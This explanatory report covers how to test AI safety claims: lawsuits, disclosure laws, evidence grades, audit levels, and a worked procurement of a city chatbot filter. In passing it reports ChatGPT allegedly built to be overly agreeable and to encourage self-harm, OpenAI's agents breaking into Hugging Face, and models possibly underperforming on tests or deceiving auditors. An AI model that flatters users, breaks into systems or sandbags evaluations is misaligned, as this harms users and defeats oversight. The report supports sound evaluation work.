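As of early December 2026, the FTC did not appear to have accused any of the companies of breaking the law. An open investigation is weak evidence about a product, and a buyer should not treat it as a finding.

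### Eight states sue OpenAI

On the day of the FTC's demands, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks.

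In its reply, reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, though "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also called for policies covering the whole industry and "not just one company".

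A court could check whether the parental controls exist and work as OpenAI described them. The claim that they are "industry-leading" is harder to test without comparing ChatGPT with its rivals. OpenAI's admission that no system is perfect may help it, but a general caution does not necessarily excuse a misleading statement elsewhere. Much will probably depend on what particular advertisements said and what OpenAI knew when it published them.

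The states are asking for civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, which goes well beyond correcting an advertisement. A judge would have to decide what counts as showing alignment, which experts disagree about.

Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. State suits can still be very expensive for a company. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the eight states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. No court appears to have ruled on the eight states' claims by early December.

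### Laws that reach safety statements directly

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that specifically govern what AI developers say. It applies only to developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about whether they are following it.

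Under California's law, a large developer can no longer publish a safety framework and then ignore it, as it could when such promises were voluntary. But the developer still decides most of what the framework promises. The law also excuses a false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, whereas good faith is no defence to a deception charge under the FTC Act. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales.

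SB 53 would do little to help a school district. It defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false claim about how a chatbot handles self-harm would normally fall outside that definition, as would almost any claim by a two-person company selling a filter.

A European directive on green marketing, Directive (EU) 2024/825, offers another model. Since September 27, 2026, it has barred companies from displaying a sustainability label unless a public authority established the label or the label is based on a certification scheme that meets certain conditions. The scheme must be open to any company that meets its requirements and provide for suspending or withdrawing the label. Someone independent of both the company and the scheme's owner must check compliance.

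A similar rule for AI would ban a badge that a vendor designed and awarded to itself. It would probably also have covered a scheme like TRUSTe's, in which the seal's owner decided which websites deserved it. But a vendor could still choose and pay its certifier, and the Gujarat experiment suggests how much that can distort the results. An official rule might also give a weak certificate more credibility than it deserves.

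The directive also bans generic claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance, for example by meeting the standard for the EU's official Ecolabel. AI has no equivalent of the Ecolabel for "safe" or "aligned", so a direct copy of this rule would stop both honest and dishonest vendors from using those words. The directive's rule on promises would be easier to apply to AI. A company that advertises its future environmental performance needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must regularly check its progress. A legislature could require the same of a developer that advertises how carefully it will handle its next model.

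### Whether the threat of a lawsuit makes claims more honest

Legal liability adds to the cost of making a false claim, but if regulators catch few offenders, penalties must be large to deter sellers. A seller that would gain $1 million from a false claim and has a 5% chance of being caught loses money on average only if the penalty exceeds $20 million. Evolv estimated that customers' right to cancel their contracts put about $10.5 million of its future revenue at risk. Legal fees and bad publicity add to the cost of a case, but a seller might still expect to profit from a false claim.

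Investigations produce information that buyers cannot get themselves. No school could have made Evolv hand over its correspondence about the "fully independent" report. An order against one company also shows others what a regulator expects. A district can use the order's terms by asking every vendor for evidence that would meet the Evolv definition.

The danger is that companies learn to say less. A regulator can try to disprove a vendor's published miss rate of 2%, but it has almost nothing to disprove in a competitor's promise of "peace of mind for parents." Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of several of the incidents that investigators are now examining, and other developers may conclude that disclosure is unwise. SB 53 reduces this problem for the largest developers by requiring them to publish a framework and report serious incidents to the state. No comparable rule requires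 sellers of school filters to publish their miss rates. A school district can still ask for the rate in writing before it buys, and a vendor that answers has made an objective claim that it needs evidence to support.

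## What evidence should a buyer or legislator demand?

A school district can enforce a written miss rate, but someone still has to check whether the figure is true. How much checking a buyer should insist on depends mainly on who gets hurt if the claim is wrong.

### Five grades of evidence

The scale below sorts evidence by how hard it would be for a seller to produce if the product didn't work. It combines published proposals with research findings on signals, audits and tests. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has measured how well it works.

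| Grade | What the seller hands over | Who can check it | What faking it would cost | Claims it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare assertion | A sentence in a brochure | Nobody | Nothing | Ones the buyer can confirm at a glance, such as which languages a product supports |
| 2. Documented self-report | The version, the test method, the number of cases and all the results, including bad ones | A reader can spot gaps and contradictions but cannot confirm the figures | A few hours with a language model, plus the legal risk of a precise false statement | Low-stakes claims, and research that the seller describes as unfinished |
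| 3. Results others can reproduce | The test cases, the scoring rules and access to the same version | Anyone with the skill to rerun the test | The work of tuning the product to the published cases | Claims about ordinary behaviour that a public test covers well |
| 4. Independent test of the version sold | The product itself, for testing on cases the seller has not seen | The tester, and readers of the tester's own account | About as much as building a working product, unless the seller deceives or influences the tester | Claims whose failure could injure someone |
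| 5. Continued independent testing with incident reporting | The same as grade 4 after every important change, plus prompt notice of failures | The tester, the buyer and other customers, over several years | Keeping the product working, or hiding its failures from all of them | Products that change often or that people try to defeat |

The grade describes the evidence for one claim, not the quality of the product. If a laboratory finds that a filter misses 30% of dangerous replies, the buyer has grade 4 evidence that the filter is poor. An excellent filter from a new company may have only grade 1 evidence until somebody tests it.

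The likelihood ratio probably rises most between grades 3 and 4, because at grade 4 the seller can no longer tune the product to cases it has seen.

Some claims cannot reach grade 4 yet. There is no settled test of whether a developer could keep control of a far more capable AI system, so even a careful and sincere claim that it could is still a documented self-report.

### What a good report contains

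Developers who want to write a thorough grade 2 document can follow STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. Under STREAM, a report should state the exact version tested, which safeguards were on, the number of questions, the scoring method and the uncertainty in the result. It should also include a sample question and state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability.

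The developer should also disclose two less obvious items near the end of the checklist: how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed in any important way. The first would show, for example, if staff had only two days to read the results.

STREAM covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could meet every requirement while clearly describing a weak test. McCaslin and colleagues also note that outsiders may be unable to repeat even a well-described test, because the questions or the model version may be private. A report that follows STREAM therefore reaches grade 2 and only sometimes grade 3. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the checklist with three developers' reports from spring 2025, partly to identify which items companies would find hard to supply.

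Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a sample question about a pathogen could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving such details out of the report and including a statement from an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that has seen them. Readers then have to trust that body, as they have to trust METR about its redacted findings at Anthropic, but that is better than trusting the seller. A vendor of school filters has fewer such secrets. It may want to hide how its filter works, but a buyer can measure how often the filter fails without knowing that.

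### Arguments that connect the evidence to the claim

Test results alone do not show that a product is safe. A vendor may have good evidence that its filter catches 98% of dangerous messages written by adults in English, and conclude that the filter protects pupils. To support that conclusion, the vendor also needs to argue that pupils write like those adults.

A safety case makes the seller explain how the evidence supports a claim of safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues divide it into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two. The writer sends the case to a red team, which looks for flaws in it. The red team either returns it with criticisms or passes it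 to the decision-maker, who can also send it back.

Safety cases are well established outside AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates their use in the nuclear industry to 1965 and stresses that engineers in such industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a less continuous process, in which a developer typically prepares a safety case before a major decision and an independent third party reviews it.

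A safety case's place on the five-grade scale depends on its evidence, which can range from self-report to years of outside testing. A buyer should grade the evidence for each step separately, because the weakest necessary step limits the whole argument.

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, propose a related standard for AI in health care. Regulators already expect a company to explain how a medical product could work, for instance how a cuffless monitor gets blood pressure from the way light passes through skin. Williams and colleagues want a comparable explanation for why an AI therapy product would act in patients' interests, at three levels:

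- the developer writes down the values the product should follow, based on the ethical codes of clinical practice;
- it trains the model towards those values and measures whether the training worked;
- it watches the product in use for slow harms, such as growing dependence, as a supervisor watches a therapist's work over time.

Williams and colleagues chose this kind of argument by elimination. A developer could try to show that a system is incapable of harm, that something outside it prevents harm, or that people can trust it even though it could do harm. A therapy chatbot can say harmful things, which rules out the first argument. Filters catch single dangerous messages but not harm that builds up over months, so the second argument is insufficient. That leaves trust, which they admit is the argument the field is least able to support.

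#### Whether it is too early to set a standard

Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for the most advanced systems. Researchers don't know how to phrase the main claim, how to quantify their confidence in an argument, or whether future models will deliberately do badly on tests. A rule that required today's methods could force companies to keep using them after researchers find better ones.

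These proposals allow for revision. STREAM's first edition is explicitly "version 1", and Williams and colleagues want the threshold for a sufficient argument to rise as the science improves. They also present the immaturity of the science as a reason to adopt their standard now, because adoption would push developers to create the missing measurements.

That might happen, but until researchers agree on how to measure a product's values, a developer could meet much of an aspirational standard with persuasive prose. A regulator can reduce this risk by accepting an alignment-plausibility argument only in addition to evidence about patients. The objection is weak for narrow claims, such as a filter's miss rate.

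### How far inside an outsider must look

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. The levels differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes them in detail.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
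|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly using the model from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with partial access to the model's inner workings, logs and staff interviews | Sloppy safety work and cherry-picked results | Secret training of other models, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
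| 3 | Years, with full access | Most concealment | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, including checks on computing hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already carry out level 1 audits but not those at levels 3 and 4. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI companies, and those organisations would gain if audits became compulsory. The paper nonetheless states openly what audits at its cheaper levels cannot find.

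The cost of checking a claim depends heavily on what is being claimed. An auditor at level 1 spends several hundred thousand dollars and still relies on the company's word, because a claim about a whole company's safety depends on what happens in private. A city testing a filter has to trust the vendor much less, because it can see all of the filter's output.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to name the version and settings it depends on. If those change, the finding should lapse and the certificate should drop to a lower status. To protect secrets, auditors can work on company premises with monitored devices. Both sides can also use software that lets an auditor test a model without seeing its files, while hiding the test questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried such software, but only on small systems that no customer was using.

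### What the proposals share

The last of the five proposals, TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, is aimed at buyers. It sets out the smallest set of records that would let an outsider reconstruct why an agency bought a system. The agency writes the first record, which describes the task, the people affected and the uses it forbids. Other records identify the exact system, report tests that resemble the agency's work, and show which contract term addresses each important risk.

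| Proposal | Main user | What the evidence is about | Who chooses the tests | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers reporting weapons-related tests | One test of a model | The developer | 2, sometimes 3 |
| Safety case | Developers deciding whether to release a system | One system in one setting | The developer, with challenges from reviewers | Depends on the evidence in it |
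| Alignment plausibility | Health regulators | One product for one health use | The developer, within limits a regulator may set | 2, unless outsiders check it |
| AI Assurance Levels | Auditors of leading developers | A system at level 1, the whole company by level 3 | The auditor | 4 at level 1, approaching 5 above it |
| Minimum viable evidence package | Public agencies | One system doing one public task under contract | The agency | 4 and 5, where the stakes justify it |

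All the proposals require a claim to name a version and state a use. All except STREAM, which covers reports on newly released models, also call for continued checks after release.

Williams and colleagues consider the choice of measures "fundamentally the developer's prerogative", while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria. The second view is safer for a buyer, because a developer knows its product best and can use that knowledge to find a test the product will pass. A buyer can still benefit from the developer's knowledge by asking it to suggest tests and then adding others.

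The proposals also differ on whether to examine the company or the product. Brundage and colleagues want to examine the whole company because a model can do damage before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. That risk matters a great deal to a legislator, but a city choosing a filter can mostly ignore it.

### A city buys a chatbot filter

The figures in this example are invented. A city runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing, benefits and health services, and sends 200,000 replies a month. After reading old conversations, staff estimate that one reply in 2,000 could seriously harm a person in crisis, for example by encouraging self-harm. The city wants a filter that checks every reply and replaces dangerous ones with a crisis-line number and an offer to speak to staff.

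Before looking at any product, the city decides what would be good enough. It will buy a filter only if a trial gives it good reason to believe that the filter misses fewer than 8% of dangerous replies and blocks fewer than 4% of ordinary harmless ones. To put the burden of proof on the seller, the city requires the upper end of the 95% interval for each rate (a range of true rates reasonably consistent with the trial's result) to be below the limit.

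#### The claim and the paperwork

Three vendors bid. A large security company advertises that its filter "blocks 99% of harmful content". A start-up with five employees and no certificates claims 95%. The third vendor is a reseller. The city sends each of them a one-page request. It asks for the version and settings on offer, the AI model behind them, every test from the past year, the number of harmless replies blocked, and who designed, ran and paid for each test. It ends with two further questions:

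- When did the filter last fail a customer, and what did you change?
- Will you let us test it for four weeks without your staff watching?

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Hacks for better AI procurement* encourages buyers to ask such basic questions, because a vendor should be able to explain in plain language what success and failure look like for its product.

The large company replies that the 99% figure comes from a test on 400 messages written by its own staff, of which the filter missed four. The test used version 3.8, but the company is selling version 4.1, and the test did not count harmless replies that the filter blocked. This is grade 2 evidence about an older product. The start-up sends 1,000 test cases and a program for rerunning them. City staff rerun them in an afternoon and also get 95%, which is grade 3 evidence. This confirms that the start-up reported its test accurately,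 but it may have tuned the filter to those cases.

The reseller refuses to allow a test, citing trade secrets. The city offers to sign a confidentiality agreement and to test only the filter's output. When the reseller still refuses, the city drops the filter. Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company denies access without a good reason.

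#### The trial

The city hires a university laboratory, pays it directly and lets it publish the results. TAIRC reports that a federal memorandum, M-25-22, similarly advises agencies to use data in continuing evaluations that they define themselves, that resembles real use and that the vendor cannot obtain. The memorandum does not bind cities, but they can still follow it.

The laboratory assembles three sets of replies, with every reply taken from a different conversation. Dangerous replies are rare in the old records, so laboratory staff and local crisis counsellors pose as residents and provoke the unfiltered chatbot until they have 500 dangerous replies, 300 from short conversations and 200 from conversations of more than 20 messages. The laboratory then removes personal details from past conversations and draws 2,000 harmless replies from them at random. It adds 200 harmless replies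 on sensitive subjects, such as how to register a death. Two counsellors separately label all 2,700 replies, and a third settles disagreements. At a minute per reply, the first two spend 90 hours in total.

The laboratory runs both filters, along with a free list of banned words for comparison.

| Result | Large company | Start-up | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies missed, out of 500 | 60 (12%) | 20 (4%) | 310 (62%) |
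| 95% interval for the miss rate | 9.4–15.1% | 2.6–6.1% | 57.7–66.1% |
| Missed in short conversations, out of 300 | 14 (4.7%) | 8 (2.7%) | 180 (60%) |
| Missed in long conversations, out of 200 | 46 (23%) | 12 (6%) | 130 (65%) |
| Ordinary harmless replies blocked, out of 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 50 (2.5%) | 90 (4.5%) |
| 95% interval for the false-alarm rate | 0.6–1.5% | 1.9–3.3% | 3.7–5.5% |
| Sensitive harmless replies blocked, out of 200 | 18 (9%) | 38 (19%) | 120 (60%) |

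The start-up's filter meets both limits. The large company's filter exceeds the limit on misses, since even the lower end of its interval is above 8%. If the trial had included only 100 dangerous replies and the start-up's filter had missed 4, its miss rate would still have been 4%, but the interval would have run up to about 9.8% and the city could not have accepted the filter.

The large company may have been sincere. Its filter missed 4.7% in short conversations, fairly close to its claim, and its staff may never have tested it on long ones. The overall rates also depend on the mix of conversations. If far fewer than 40% of the city's dangerous replies come from long conversations, the large company's filter would do better in practice than in the trial, so the city should check that proportion before relying on the comparison.

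#### What the rates mean in a month

The chatbot produces about 100 dangerous replies a month. The large company's filter would let about 12 of them through and the start-up's about 4. The large company's filter would also block about 2,000 harmless replies a month and the start-up's about 5,000.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* warns that buyers often ask about "accuracy" when precision and recall also matter. The start-up's filter catches 96% of dangerous replies (its recall), but only about 2% of the replies it blocks are dangerous (its precision). Accuracy is the share of all replies that a filter handles correctly. The start-up's filter would be 97.5% accurate, while a filter that never blocked anything would be 99.95% accurate. A city that chose on accuracy alone would therefore prefer the second filter, which would let through all 100 dangerous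 replies.

The city, not the laboratory, should decide whether eight fewer dangerous replies are worth 3,000 more false alarms. The city accepts this exchange because residents can still reach a person when the filter blocks a reply. It is less happy that someone asking how to register a death would get a crisis-line number about one time in five. It will pay the full fee only after the start-up halves that rate without exceeding the limit on misses.

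#### The contract

The trial is grade 4 evidence about one version on one date. The contract extends it to grade 5 with these terms:

- **Updates.** The start-up gives 14 days' notice before it changes the model, the settings or its instructions to the model. The city keeps the old version until the new one passes a trial on fresh cases. The start-up may install an urgent security fix at once, and the laboratory tests it within a week.
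- **Monitoring.** Each month the laboratory holds 50 staged conversations with the live chatbot that are likely to produce dangerous replies.
- **Incident notice.** The start-up tells the city within 24 hours if it learns that the filter has stopped working or has let a dangerous reply through, here or at another customer using the same version. It explains the cause in writing within 30 days.
- **Payment.** A fifth of each quarter's fee depends on passing that quarter's tests.
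- **Liability.** The start-up covers the city's losses from a breach up to twice the annual fee, and without limit if it concealed a failure it knew about. It must carry insurance for this.
- **Exit.** After two failed tests in a row, the city can leave without a penalty and take its data with it.

Staged conversations are necessary because a random sample of delivered replies would include almost no dangerous ones. About 4 of the roughly 195,000 replies delivered each month are dangerous, so an employee who read 1,000 random replies a month would find a dangerous one about every four years.

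Most of these terms have precedents. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) advises buyers to tie payment to functions they have tested and to protect their right to leave. For systems that pose a substantial risk, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a guide to buying AI for the justice system, lists extra terms that include independent validation of performance claims, success criteria for pilots and audit rights for independent experts.

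A buyer can also ask for too much. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* cautions that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail, and that no contract removes all the risk. Unlimited liability for every harmful reply a filter misses might drive away honest vendors, who know that no filter is perfect. It might also attract a reckless vendor that couldn't pay the damages.

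Six months later, the start-up replaces the AI model in its filter. On 500 fresh dangerous replies, the new version misses 45, or 9%. The city keeps the old version while the start-up fixes the new one, which misses 22 three weeks later and passes. The product's name does not change, so a city without the update clause might have learned of the problem only after a resident was harmed.

#### How a vendor could cheat

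The start-up runs the filter on its own servers, so it can keep every message the laboratory sends and tune the filter to catch those messages next time. The city therefore needs new test cases for every trial. The start-up could also try to recognise test traffic and apply a stricter setting to it. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. The laboratory can make its test traffic harder to recognise by sending it through the public chatbot, where it looks like other users' messages.

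A vendor could still neglect any hazard the city does not test for, or decide that an incident is too small to report. Public reporting makes underreporting more likely, because a vendor that reports nothing looks better than one that reports honestly. The city should treat an empty incident log as weak evidence of safety and compare it with the staged conversations and residents' complaints.

#### Who pays for the test

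The start-up could not have bid if every vendor had to buy an audit at AVERI's first level. In this tender the city pays for the testing and uses the same 2,700 replies for every bidder, so testing a second or third vendor adds little to the cost. Having the city pay the tester directly also removes the incentive that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. Vendors still have to answer questions and supply their product for testing, but a company with a working filter can do both in a few days.

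Other cities can use the results if they buy the same version for a similar purpose. Public bodies often fail to share what they learn, even internally. According to TAIRC, GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies and found that the agencies did not systematically collect lessons from them. Small towns could run one trial together, or use a narrower chatbot that needs less testing.

Chile's national digital agency created an internal "sandbox", a controlled environment for testing vendors' claims before full deployment, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. This example shows that a government can test claims centrally, so each buyer doesn't need to build its own laboratory, but it is not yet evidence that the testing leads to better purchases.

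The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025) describes how Chile's purchasing agency and a university laboratory, GobLab, developed standard bidding documents and tried them on two purchases, including a fraud-prevention system for the National Health Fund. Many vendors, including large ones, did not understand the ethical requirements, so GobLab had to create guides and training, particularly for start-ups. A buyer that raises its standards without such help may exclude small companies because they struggle with the paperwork. Chile made the documents mandatory for a time, but the World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the purchasing agency revoked them in December 2023 because of a new procurement law and issued non-binding guidance.

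Many public bodies have less freedom than this city. The Open Contracting Partnership found that they mostly buy ready-made AI, often through platforms they already use. Such a buyer may still be able to negotiate a pilot within an existing agreement. It can also run 100 of its own cases through the product before switching it on for everyone. That sample is too small to measure a low miss rate but large enough to expose a filter that barely works.

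### For a reporter with an hour

A reporter can usually find out in an hour which grade of evidence supports a claim. STREAM's questions are about weapons tests, but several apply to any safety claim.

1. **Ten minutes.** Copy out the exact claim and look for the document behind it. If there is none, the claim is a bare assertion.
2. **Twenty minutes.** Search the document for the version tested, the safeguards that were on, the number of cases, an example of a case, and the result that would have counted as failure. Note which are missing.
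3. **Ten minutes.** Find out who designed the test, who paid for it and who could change the report. If the answer is the seller each time, the evidence is no better than grade 2, unless outsiders can rerun the test.
4. **Fifteen minutes.** Ask the company whether customers get the version it tested, and what its worst result was. Ask an outside tester, if there is one, whether the company removed anything.
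5. **Five minutes.** Word the claim to fit its grade. At grade 1 the company "says" its product is safe, at grade 2 "the company's own tests found" a result, and at grade 4 or above a named laboratory "found" it.

If the company doesn't reply before the deadline, the story can include the unanswered question.

### For a legislator drafting a disclosure duty

To avoid rewarding sellers who publish nothing, the duty should apply to a type of product, such as any filter sold to protect children or any chatbot sold to a hospital. A workable bill could contain these provisions:

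- The seller publishes the version tested, the conditions, the number of cases, the miss rate, the false-alarm rate, and who ran and paid for the test. A seller that has not tested its product must state that plainly.
- It includes every test of that version from the past year, so that it cannot publish only the best one.
- It updates the disclosure within a fixed period after any change that could affect the results.
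- It reports serious incidents to a regulator, which publishes summaries. Prompt reporting reduces the penalty for an incident, and concealment increases it.
- It may withhold details that would help attackers or competitors, but must show them to the regulator or an approved tester, who publishes a statement on whether they support the claim.
- The regulator can buy the product anonymously and test it.
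- The statute sets the duty to disclose, while the regulator sets the test methods and must review them every two years.

The last provision is meant to keep the law from requiring outdated methods. It lets the regulator replace a test that has become too easy without waiting for a new act.

To limit the cost for small companies, the legislature can fund a shared set of hidden test cases and let sellers below a certain size use it for free. It should be more reluctant to exempt them from testing altogether, because the danger to a pupil does not depend on the size of the company that made the filter. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation. That would be excessive for a first law on school filters, but a legislature that requires outside audits of the largest developers will need some way to notice when an auditor has become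 too lenient.
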